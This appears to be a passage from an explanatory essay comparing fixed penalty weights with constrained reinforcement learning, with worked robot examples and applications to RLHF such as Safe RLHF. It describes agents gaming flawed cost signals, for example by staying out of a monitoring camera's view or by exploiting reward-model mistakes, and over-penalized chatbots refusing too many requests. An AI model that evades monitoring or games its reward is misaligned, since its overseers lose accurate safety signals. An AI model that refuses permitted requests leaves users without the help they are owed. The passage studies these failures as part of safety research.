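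These thresholds describe the best policy under the penalty. They don't guarantee that the policies the agent runs before finding it are safe. If an agent learns only from the rewards it receives, even an enormous penalty has no effect on it until its first accident. Massiani and colleagues say that they don't address safe learning. They also leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy.

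Thomas and colleagues do reduce the harm during training, because their agent learns from simulated steps as well as real ones. It learns a model of how its body moves and uses that model to simulate the next ten steps. Since the designer has specified which states are unsafe, the algorithm can penalise the agent for a simulated fall.

They tested this on a simulated humanoid and simulated robots with one, two and four legs. The algorithm earned at least as much reward as several methods without such a model, including a Lagrangian one, with a fraction of the violations. Larger penalties reduced violations during training but slowed learning. The agents still fell, partly because the model's first data came from random actions. The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the safety proof, which plans for the worst of the model's predictions. The tested one plans for the average, which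 worked better, probably because planning for the worst case made the agents too cautious to explore.

A huge penalty can also make learning harder. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for falling into lava on a small grid and found that small penalties led to unsafe policies, while large ones took longer to learn from. So a designer who sets a very large penalty to make sure the optimal policy is safe may make that policy harder to learn.

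### Charging only for the excess

A designer who can accept some harm can still use a fixed weight, provided that the penalty is an exact one, which applies only to expected cost above the limit. With a limit of 10, the warehouse robot then maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \mu\,\max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - 10\big)$$

| Policy | Return | Expected cost | Score at μ = 0.31 | Score at μ = 1 | Score at μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
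| Always A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A or B with equal chance | 5 | 10 | **5** | **5** | **5** |
| Always B | 8 | 20 | 4.9 | −2 | −992 |
| Always C | 10 | 40 | 0.7 | −20 | −2,990 |

The constrained optimum has the highest penalized return at every weight μ above 0.3. Starting from route A, the robot gains 0.3 of return with each extra unsafe step. The first 10 carry no penalty, so the robot takes them. Each one after that carries a penalty of μ, which is more than the 0.3 it adds, so the robot stops at the limit.

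The robot can't receive this penalty as a reward, because the penalty depends on the average over all the crossings the policy could produce, which can't be computed from a single crossing. If the designer instead penalizes each crossing for its own excess over 10, always taking B scores 8 − 10μ, and the even mixture scores 5 − 5μ because half of its crossings go over. The robot always takes B at μ = 0.4 and always takes A at any weight above 0.6, and the mixture is never the unique best policy at any weight. Zahavy and colleagues' result rules out, in general, replacing the penalty with a reward based only on the current state and action, since a penalty on the average excess belongs to the class of objectives they studied.

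*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore puts the penalty inside the learning algorithm, P3O. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures its average cost. As it adjusts the policy, it predicts the new average cost, much as CPO does, and penalises any predicted excess over the limit with a weight κ. P3O behaves like unconstrained PPO until the prediction exceeds the limit, at which point the cost counts with the full weight κ. Unlike CPO, P3O needs no separate recovery step if it starts with an unsafe policy.

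Although the weight κ is fixed, the pressure on the agent switches between zero and κ according to the measured cost. As with any constrained method, the designer has to supply a limit and a separate cost signal. Ramirez and colleagues therefore exempt penalties on violations from their criticism and count them as constrained optimisation.

The theorem behind P3O requires κ to be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. The warehouse example shows that it should be strictly larger, because when κ is exactly 0.3, always taking B scores the same as the mixture. The designer doesn't know the multiplier and can't just choose a huge κ, because the worst-case error in P3O's approximation grows in proportion to κ. One version of the algorithm raises κ step by step up to a maximum. Another rescales the estimated advantages of each action to a standard range, so one κ can work for many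 tasks. Doubling all the rewards would then make little difference, which removes one of the main reasons ordinary penalty weights don't transfer between tasks.

Some methods apply the same idea to individual states. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of tools for testing safe driving algorithms, uses one fixed factor in place of a neural network that learns a multiplier for every state. The network can give stricter safety guarantees, but it tends to oscillate. Zhang and colleagues point out that any fixed factor gives only an approximate answer in critically dangerous states, where the multiplier may tend to infinity. This is one reason their Unrolling Safety Layer then corrects the actions the policy proposes.

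A penalty that vanishes at the limit also gives the agent no reason to stay well below it. One remedy is to keep rewarding the agent, at a lower rate, for reducing harm below the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this can make policies so cautious that they never reach the goal, because the reward never levels off. In the warehouse, any reward above 0.3 per unsafe step avoided would send the robot back to route A.

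The paper proposes a curve that flattens out well below the limit. With the curve's parameter and the weight both set to 1, the warehouse robot would settle at about 8.8 unsafe steps and a return of 4.6. It would give up a little return to stay just over one step below the limit.

### Could a cleverer reward replace the limit?

The reward hypothesis is that a single reward can capture any goal. If this were true of safety limits, fixed penalties would fail because the reward was poorly designed, and a better reward would make the separate constraint unnecessary.

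A limit on average cost is a counterexample. With a limit of 10, always taking route A is acceptable and always taking B is not, so A ranks above B. But an even mixture of the two ranks above A, since it is also acceptable and earns more. No reward can produce this ranking, even one that depends on everything that happened during the crossing. If A has a higher expected score than B, it also has a higher expected score than any mixture of them, because the mixture's score lies between the two.

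*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why even the right weight isn't enough. If Bob always plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does, so she has no reason to vary her own moves. She needs to vary them only if Bob can adapt. A fixed weight is like a Bob who never adapts, while a multiplier that the algorithm keeps adjusting is like one who does, because the penalty for unsafe steps rises as soon as the robot settles on route B.

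Other researchers have asked more generally which goals a reward can express. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify every requirement a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* includes a method that correctly determines when no suitable reward function exists. Both papers treat the hypothesis as true of some goals but not others, and it does not hold for a limit on an average.

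A fixed penalty can be enough for a limit on a total, as long as the agent can keep count. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 crossings with a limit of 10,000 unsafe steps, and the robot's state includes the number it has used so far. The designer can apply a penalty of 0.4 to each unsafe step beyond the limit as it occurs. The robot's best plan is then to take route B 500 times and route A 500 times, which reaches the limit exactly and gives an average return of 5 per crossing. Replacing one more A with a B would add 6 to the return but 8 to the penalty.

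This robot reaches the constrained optimum with a fixed weight and without choosing at random. Any weight above 0.3 would do, so this is probably the best answer a defender of rewards can give to the argument from mixtures. But the designer has written the limit into the reward as a budget, and still has to know it just as precisely. The reward also doesn't depend on when the robot uses the budget, so the robot could make all 500 dangerous crossings in a row.

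The match is exact only because every crossing by B has 20 unsafe steps. When the number of unsafe steps varies by chance, a cap on each run's total is stricter than a cap on the average. A robot that must never exceed the cap then has to leave a margin below it, which lowers its return.

### Soft preferences and simple tools

Many quantities that designers penalise are not safety requirements. A designer may want a robot to move smoothly or use less power without being able to say how much would be too much. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, agree that a penalty often suits such cases better, because a limit would draw a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable where the problem has none. They recommend deciding whether a quantity is a preference or a requirement before choosing a method.

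A fixed penalty is easy to use because the designer writes one objective and trains with familiar tools. It often gives acceptable results after moderate tuning. A constrained method adds more settings, and its training may oscillate or even diverge.

The extra computing is small, however. In Ramirez and colleagues' digit-recognition experiment, a typical run took 8.30 minutes with a constraint and 8.17 with a fixed penalty. In their 400-point classification task, the constraint added about 5%. A designer who needs two or more runs to tune a penalty therefore uses far more computing time than a single constrained run would, provided that the constrained method works the first time.

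Their more serious objection to "good enough" is about accountability. Lowering a penalty weight after a disappointing test can look like routine tuning, even if the robot now takes more unsafe steps. But if someone raises the limit from 10 to 15, they have openly changed the requirement, and others can object. In principle, a team could get the same benefit from a fixed penalty by publishing a limit and testing every trained agent against it. The training itself wouldn't aim at the limit, but for an agent that trains entirely in a simulator, testing before release might be enough.

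In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023), Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues argue for penalties even when safety is the goal, because a penalty may preserve the task's original best policy, whereas a constraint can exclude it. But a constraint is meant to exclude that policy if it is unsafe. They also concede in a footnote that their argument doesn't apply to navigation, where safe policies have to avoid obstacles, although much of their testing was on navigation.

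They also cite earlier successes with penalties, but these are weak support for a fixed weight. One is Tessler and colleagues' method, which learns its weight during training. Another is PPO, whose constraint limits how far the policy moves in one update and is unrelated to harm.

Marchesini and colleagues make a stronger point about information. Constrained methods usually learn from a signal that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to collide many times to learn which situations are dangerous. Marchesini and colleagues instead give the algorithm rules, such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead. When a rule applies to the robot's situation, the algorithm samples similar situations and checks what the policy would do in each. If the policy would break the rule in 30 out of 100, the penalty is 0.3. The robot can therefore receive a penalty before it hits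 anything. After an unsafe event that no rule covered, the algorithm adds a new rule for that action in that area.

In simulated navigation and standard robot tasks, agents with this penalty performed better than the alternatives and visited far fewer unsafe states. The alternatives, which included constrained agents and agents with an ordinary penalty, all learned from the cruder collision signal. The improvement therefore probably came from the rules rather than from using a penalty instead of a constraint. A constrained method could limit the same measure of danger.

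## Does a constraint only move the problem to the cost function and the limit?

Marchesini and colleagues' agents probably avoided danger because the researchers had given them a better description of it. A constraint limits whatever the cost function counts but does not itself describe the danger, so an agent with a faulty cost function can stay within its limit and still hurt people.

Ray and colleagues discuss an objection from research on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends. Critics suspect that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", because a cost function can fail in the same way that reward functions often do, by looking right but encouraging the wrong behaviour.

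Ray and colleagues reply that designers don't have to write the cost function by hand, because methods that learn a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function too. They also conjecture that constraints make safety requirements easier to learn and to carry over between tasks, and more likely to hold. They give reasons for these conjectures but no experiments, though later studies test parts of the conjectures.

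### Harm that the cost function misses

Suppose a camera counts the warehouse robot's unsafe steps. It covers the corner on route B well, but on route C, through the middle, it records only one unsafe step in five. Route C has a return of 10 and 40 unsafe steps, of which the camera records 8. With a limit of 10, route C appears safe, and it has the highest return. A constrained method therefore sends the robot down route C on every crossing, with four times the permitted number of unsafe steps, and the multiplier settles at zero because the recorded number is within the limit.

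A fixed penalty weight of 0.35 does no better, because route C scores 10 − 0.35 × 8 = 7.2 and the other two routes score 2 or less. A weight above 1 would send the robot round the edge, but choosing one would be a matter of luck.

Training also makes such gaps more dangerous than ordinary measurement errors. If the camera raises false alarms on some route, the robot avoids that route and loses a little return, but if the camera misses real harm, the route's recorded cost is too low and training steers the robot towards it. When the recorded cost is over the limit, the robot can reduce it by taking more care or by staying out of the camera's view, and training favours whichever loses less reward.

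Safety Gym's cost signals have gaps of this kind. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, a step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, however many unsafe things it does at once. Ten steps in a danger zone followed by ten steps of pushing a fragile vase cost 20, but pushing the vase through the danger zone for ten steps costs only 10. A designer can close this gap, because the software also reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard. The easier version of the goal-reaching task includes a vase that carries no cost, so a robot could hit it in every episode and still have a recorded cost of zero.

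Counting steps also favours speed. A robot that crosses a danger zone twice as fast spends half as many steps there, so it incurs half the cost, although a collision at that speed would have four times the kinetic energy. These loopholes follow from the definitions alone, but whether a trained agent finds them depends on how much reward they bring.

### Learning the cost from feedback

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) trained agents whose designer knows the reward and the limit but not the cost function. An evaluator watches some of the agent's runs, divides each into segments, and marks a segment as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Every step then takes the label of its segment. The algorithm learns to treat a situation as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

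This method labels every unsafe step correctly, because an unsafe step always makes its segment unsafe. It can mislabel a harmless step that shares segments with unsafe ones. If a harmless step appears in six unsafe segments and four safe ones, the algorithm counts it as unsafe. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true one. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every situation, so it does not apply to the unfamiliar hazards that a designer would worry about most.

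In seven of eleven tasks, agents with a learned cost earned roughly 80% or more of the return of the best agent that knew the true cost. But for the tasks with small obstacles, the evaluator had to label every step. A person labelling 100 runs of 1,000 steps would have to make 100,000 judgements. The agents also had to behave unsafely before anyone could label their behaviour, so learning a cost this way does not make early training safer.

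It is easier for people to say which of two runs was safer. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study this kind of feedback, together with a label that marks each whole run as safe or unsafe. The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that an evaluator prefers run 1 to run 2 at

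$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{C}_2 - \hat{C}_1)}}$$

where Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ are the learned costs of the two runs. If the costs are equal, the probability is a half, and it rises towards 1 as run 2 becomes more costly.

Whether an agent meets a limit on expected cost depends on the size of the costs as well as their order. Suppose four runs have true costs of 5, 10, 15 and 90, and the learned costs are 5, 10, 15 and 30. The learned costs put the runs in the right order and, with a limit of 20, correctly show that only the last run is over. But the learned average is 15, which is under the limit, while the true average is 30. Underestimates like this are likely because one accident often leads to more, so a few runs have very high costs. Li and colleagues argue that the standard model tends to miss these extremes.

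The experiments used robot tasks similar to those in Safety Gym. Each cell gives the true cost and then the return, averaged over five training runs.

| Task and limit | True cost known | Learned from comparisons | Learned from segments | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals, 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 8.2 / 5.8 | 18.5 / 23.4 |
| Pushing a box, 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 20.1 / 1.1 | 34.9 / 3.2 |
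| Pressing buttons, 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 4.3 / −2.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 |

The agents that learned from comparisons met the limit on their learned cost but exceeded the true limit by 20% to 35%. Chirra and colleagues' method, which learns from segments, instead produced agents that were safe but achieved little. Its agents were much better at reaching goals in Chirra and colleagues' own tests, probably because the evaluator there labelled every step.

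Li and colleagues correct the standard model by training it to place unsafe runs well above the limit instead of just above it. In the four-run example, this would push the learned cost of 30 up towards 90. Of the distances they tried, 1 worked well, while 0.1 was too small and 2 made the agent too cautious. Their algorithm can adjust the distance during training, but the designer still has to choose a starting value, much like a penalty weight.

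So the first reply to the critics is partly right. Agents can learn a usable cost from feedback, but the learned cost can be too high or too low, and no one can detect the error from the agent's own records alone. Neither study shows what happens in the hardest part of the problem, when people overlook a danger or disagree about it. Chirra and colleagues used a script that read the true cost function as their evaluator, and Li and colleagues assume feedback without mistakes or inconsistencies.

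### Do prohibitions carry over to new tasks?

Ray and colleagues expect a learned cost to transfer better than a learned reward. A reward for assembling widgets is little use for assembling doodads, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. They also regard the split between things to do and things to avoid as useful prior knowledge, which narrows the search and should speed up learning.

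In theory, there is good reason to expect a separate cost function to transfer better to new tasks than a single reward. When an algorithm learns a single reward by watching an expert, that reward combines the task with the penalty for harm at a fixed weight, which may be wrong for the next task. If the cost function is separate and has its own limit, the algorithm can find a new weight for that task.

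Inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods infer a constraint from demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned constraints from a simulated ant and applied them to two other robots: an ant with two disabled legs, and a point-like robot that earned reward for moving anticlockwise round a circle. Both robots matched expert performance under the transferred constraints. Constraints from two simpler learning methods transferred badly because they were too broad. They forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than a robot trained without regard to any constraint.

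*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) learns constraints from demonstrations with one object and reuses them with others. It includes tests in which a real robot arm carries a tray and follows a wall. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), an algorithm learned constraints from 50 demonstrations on a grid and then received 50 more on a rearranged grid. It learned faster and did better than one that started from scratch on the second grid, but it had also seen twice as many demonstrations, so some of the advantage may come from the extra data.

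Chirra and colleagues transferred a learned cost function from the simple Point robot to the four-legged Doggo. They left the robot's own motion sensors out of the function, so that it depended only on the surroundings. On a goal-reaching task with a cost limit of 40, Doggo had an average cost of 37 and a return of 1.2 with the transferred function, compared with 41 and 1.5 with the true one. This test changed the robot's body but not its task, so it supports only part of the conjecture. Assembling doodads might also involve a hot soldering iron, a hazard that a cost function learned from widgets would not account for.

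The evidence that separating the constraint from the reward makes learning easier is weaker. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study by Hugessen and colleagues found that learning one combined reward is more stable than inferring a separate constraint, although the combined reward is harder to generalise. This suggests that separation helps with transfer but probably does not make learning easier.

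Somebody also has to separate the task reward from the safety cost. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that existing methods assume either a known task reward or separate judgements about performance and safety. When people only say which run they prefer, their answers mix several aims in unknown proportions. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) removes part of this requirement with an algorithm that infers shared constraints even when the demonstrators' rewards are unknown.

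### Is a limit easier to choose than a weight?

Outsiders can debate a limit and test an agent against it, which they can't do with a weight. Ramirez and colleagues add that a limit transfers more naturally between models and tasks, because it describes the outcome and not a trade-off with a particular reward.

However, what a limit allows depends on its units. In Safety Gym, cost accrues per step. If the simulator takes 10 steps a second, a limit of 25 allows two and a half seconds of danger per episode, but at 50 steps a second it allows half a second. Changing the step rate for technical reasons therefore changes the safety requirement, much as rescaling the rewards changes the effect of a penalty weight. The designer can avoid this by stating the limit in seconds.

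The limit can also be arbitrary. Ray and colleagues want it to mark the point where extra safety stops being useful. But they used a limit of 25 for three different robots in both sparse and crowded layouts, and 25 is unlikely to be that point for all of them. For goal-reaching tasks, Li and colleagues set the limit at 20 and Chirra and colleagues set it at 40. Li and colleagues say they scaled their limits to the difficulty of the task. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but on a factory floor a harder job wouldn't normally make more accidents acceptable.

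To choose the limit carefully, a designer has to weigh harm against benefit, just as when choosing a penalty weight. The constrained method better informs that judgement, because the multiplier it settles on measures how much return is lost by tightening the limit. The designer can then decide whether the limit is worth that loss.

Some limits are impossible to meet. Suppose even route A has two unsafe steps per crossing and the limit is 1. With a step size of 0.002, the multiplier rises by at least 0.002 after every crossing. It reaches 2 within 1,000 crossings and 20 within 10,000, by which time the task reward has little effect on what the robot learns. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating a multiplier that keeps growing as a warning that the limit can't be met. The warning isn't conclusive, because the multiplier also keeps growing if a safe policy exists but the agent hasn't found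 it.

### What an average of 25 allows

Suppose a policy is harmless in 39 episodes out of 40 but spends all 1,000 steps of the other in a hazard. Its expected cost per episode is 1,000/40 = 25, which exactly meets Ray and colleagues' limit. A policy that takes 25 unsafe steps at random moments in every episode also meets it. The table compares the first policy (erratic) and the second (steady) under other constraints.

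| Constraint | Erratic policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 25 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Expected cost at each time step at most 0.025 | Allowed | Allowed |
| At most 1% of episodes cost more than 100 | Ruled out | Allowed |
| At most 5% of episodes contain any unsafe step | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Worst 5% of episodes cost at most 25 on average | Ruled out | Allowed |
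| Every episode costs at most 25 | Ruled out | Allowed |
| No state visited has an expected cost above 0.025 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Canary enforces a chance constraint, which limits how often an episode's total cost C goes over a threshold ℓ:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$$

With ℓ = 100 and ε = 1%, the erratic policy fails because 2.5% of its episodes have more than 100 unsafe steps. With ε = 5% it passes, and it would pass however bad those episodes were, since 101 unsafe steps count the same as 1,000. Setting ℓ to zero limits the share of episodes with any unsafe step. At ε = 5%, that limit accepts the erratic policy and rejects the steady one. This result is reasonable if a single contact does all the damage, as with a live wire, but not if the damage grows with time in the hazard.

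Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does take severity into account. It is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes, which Tangri and Calliess write as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon} = \min_{\eta}\Big(\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big)$$

The minimizing η is the cost at which the worst fraction ε of episodes begins. With ε = 5%, half of the erratic policy's worst episodes cost 1,000 and the other half cost nothing, so η is 0 and the CVaR is 25/0.05 = 500. The steady policy's CVaR is 25. For the erratic policy to match that, its disastrous episodes would have to be twenty times rarer, at one in 800.

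One per-step limit that Wachi and colleagues list still allows the erratic policy, even though a limit on each time step sounds stricter than a limit on the total. It requires the expected cost at every time step to stay below a threshold. At each step, the erratic policy is in the hazard in one episode out of 40, so its expected cost per step is 0.025. This is still an average over episodes, so the 39 harmless episodes offset the disastrous one.

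A per-state constraint doesn't allow this. It averages only over the actions that the policy might choose in its current state:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[c(s,a)\big] \le d \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ that the agent visits}$$

A robot inside a hazard incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does, so any limit d below 1 rules out every policy that enters a hazard. Such a strict constraint may leave no acceptable policy, and satisfying it from the start of learning requires the kind of prior knowledge that shields and safety layers need.

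None of these alternatives fixes a bad cost function. If breaking the vase has no cost, a robot can break it in every episode and still satisfy every constraint in the table. Chance and CVaR constraints also require the designer to choose a probability or a fraction as well as a limit.

Rare disasters are also hard to measure. Ray and colleagues updated their simpler robots after every 30 episodes. The erratic policy would have no disaster in 47% of such batches, so its measured cost would be zero in those and at least 33 in the rest. If disasters happened only once in 800 episodes, 96% of batches would contain none, and in those batches the policy would look exactly like one that never enters a hazard. Tangri and Calliess also find that estimates of CVaR become unstable when the permitted probability of a violation is small.

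## How does the argument apply to training language models?

Developers usually tune a chatbot on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that has learned to imitate good answers. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes text generation as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one).

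Developers can use fixed weights at several points in training a language model. A developer who wants answers to be both helpful and harmless can score each quality, then subtract the harmfulness score, multiplied by a weight, from the helpfulness score. A developer with several reward models has to choose a weight for each. Developers also usually penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour, because a model trained only to maximise reward learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, and its weight is called β.

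### A limit on harmful answers

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the weight on harmfulness with a limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls their objective the standard one for constrained RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images.

The 70 annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

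Annotators were more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference. This modestly supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that separate safety requirements are easier to learn, although the comparison is about how people label answers rather than how algorithms learn from the labels.

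The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data. Rankings alone would not have been enough for the cost model. Adding 5 to every cost leaves every ranking unchanged, so a limit on the cost would mean nothing. The safe and unsafe labels fix the zero point. For a pair in which answer 1 is the more harmful, the cost model minimises

$$-\log\sigma(C_1 - C_2)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_1 C_1)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_2 C_2)$$

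Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term trains the model to rank the two answers, and the other terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and the scores of safe ones below it.

Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They used a Lagrangian method with an unusual update for the multiplier:

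$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(J_c - d)$$

Because the update works on the logarithm, the multiplier can't become zero or negative, but it also responds slowly when it is small. With their later step size, α = 0.04, and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by about 0.083 and a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.0008. A model that behaves well for a long time and then becomes harmful could therefore go uncorrected for many updates.

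The researchers tuned Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds. In each round they collected and labelled new answers, trained new reward and cost models, and tuned the chatbot against them. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke the latest version into harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set.

According to the annotators, the share of harmful answers to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, they would prefer its answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The cost model was less reliable than these results might suggest, since in the last two rounds it misclassified about one in seven test answers as safe or unsafe.

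Three rounds of fresh data probably account for much of the improvement, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the limit. To isolate that effect, Dai and colleagues compared their method with fixed weights.

### Are the weights as sensitive as in robotics?

Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on harmfulness: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each tuned model's answers with the original model's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better.

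The useful weights therefore lay somewhere between 0.5 and 5, a range about as narrow as the 1 to 5 for Achiam and colleagues' simulated ants. However, a designer would probably find a usable weight sooner for the chatbot, because the reward and cost models both learn from comparisons and so have scores in similar units. In either model, a difference of 1 multiplies the odds that an annotator picks one answer over the other by about 2.7. A weight of 1 is therefore a natural first guess. A robot's designer has no similar starting point, because nothing relates a unit of running speed to a unit of motor torque.

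Too heavy a penalty also does less damage to a chatbot than to the ants, because a language model can already write fluently when this kind of training starts. An over-penalized chatbot refuses too many requests, but developers can tune it again from the same starting point.

A better fixed weight may still exist, since the researchers tested nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. Their own method also uses other fixed weights. They kept the drift penalty at 0.1 throughout, and they set the weight on a term that preserves what the model learned from its original examples to 8, 2 and 1 in the three rounds.

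### Stopping before the reward misleads

Constraints can also address the reward model's mistakes. A reward model only approximates what people want, so pursuing its score too far can make the answers worse (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use constraints to stop each reward from rising past the point where it is still a useful guide.

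The researchers trained GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they used the average of several other measures of quality and variety instead.

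To find the limits, the researchers first trained models on one reward at a time with no drift penalty. Each time, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They call the reward at which the score peaked the "proxy point". Because the two rewards are correlated, combining the two separate peaks does not give the best pair of limits. The researchers fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all the runs and used its highest point to set both limits.

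Their most successful method, ξ-PPO, keeps the model as close as possible to the original while holding both rewards at their proxy points. Each reward has its own multiplier, which can become negative and push the reward back down if it overshoots. A variant that only requires each reward to reach its proxy point did almost as well. Another variant, which maximised the rewards but capped each at its proxy point, did worse than both. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

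This study has a fairer baseline than most. Finding the proxy points took ten training runs, so the researchers also gave the fixed-weight method ten runs and kept its best setting. Both successful constrained methods still had higher evaluation scores. ξ-PPO was also more stable than the fixed-weight model when the researchers trained both for three times as long. The fixed-weight baseline did adjust its drift penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target, so it was not entirely fixed.

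The constrained methods still depended on the right limits, and setting them 10% higher or lower than the proxy points reduced the final score. One version searches for the limits during a single, longer run, and it got strong results with much less total computing. But it needs regular access to the true evaluation, so training would have to pause to ask people if no automatic measure were good enough. The experiments also cover only one small model, one set of conversations and two rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) has since used the method as a baseline with a language model as the reward model.

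### Calculating the weight before training

Language models are a partial exception to Ray and colleagues' claim that a designer can't work out the right penalty weight before training. Adding a token to a text has only one result, so the remaining unknowns are which answers the model tends to give and how they score. A designer can measure both without training the model further.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this to calculate the multiplier in advance. Suppose that r is an answer's reward, c is its cost and π_ref is the original model. With a drift penalty of β, the best policy at a given weight λ is

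$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The tuned model thus gives the same answers as the original, but more often if they score well and less often if they score badly. Substituting this policy into the Lagrangian gives the dual function in closed form:

$$q(\lambda) = \lambda d + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

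The right weight is the one that minimises q. Huang and colleagues write the constraint as a required improvement over the original model, which is equivalent. In their example, they sampled 128 answers from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them. Finding the weight from these scores is a small convex problem with one unknown per constraint. The designer then trains the language model only once, with that weight fixed. If the limit or β changes, the designer can reuse the scored answers to find the new weight.

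An invented example shows how much the drift penalty helps. Suppose a chatbot gives one of two answers to a prompt, each half the time. One is detailed but harmful, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the other is a refusal, with a reward and cost of 0. After ideal training, it gives the harmful answer this often:

| Weight on cost | Strong drift penalty (β = 1) | Weak drift penalty (β = 0.1) |
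|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 55% | 88% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 45% | 12% |
| 3.0 | 27% | 0.005% |

In both columns, each weight gives exactly one rate of harmful answers, and each rate between 0 and 100% comes from exactly one weight. The literal claim that no invertible map exists is therefore false here, and there are no ties like the one between the warehouse robot's routes. But as β falls, the gradual slope approaches the robot's staircase, and a small error in the weight changes the rate a lot. In practice, developers tune a model on thousands of prompts with different trade-offs, which probably smooths the curve.

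In Dai and colleagues' comparison, training included a drift penalty, so in theory some fixed weight should lead to the same model as a multiplier that has settled. Safe RLHF's advantage over weights of 1 and 2 therefore probably came from finding a better value than any of the seven fixed weights, or from how the multiplier changed during training. Huang and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for updating the multiplier before the language model has fully adapted to the multiplier's previous value, which can lead to poor convergence.

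The calculation depends on sampled answers, so it will often miss a kind of answer that the original model gives less than once in 128 attempts, even if tuning could make it common. Real training may also not reach the ideal policy. Huang and colleagues still report that their calculation predicts the safety improvement of trained models well.

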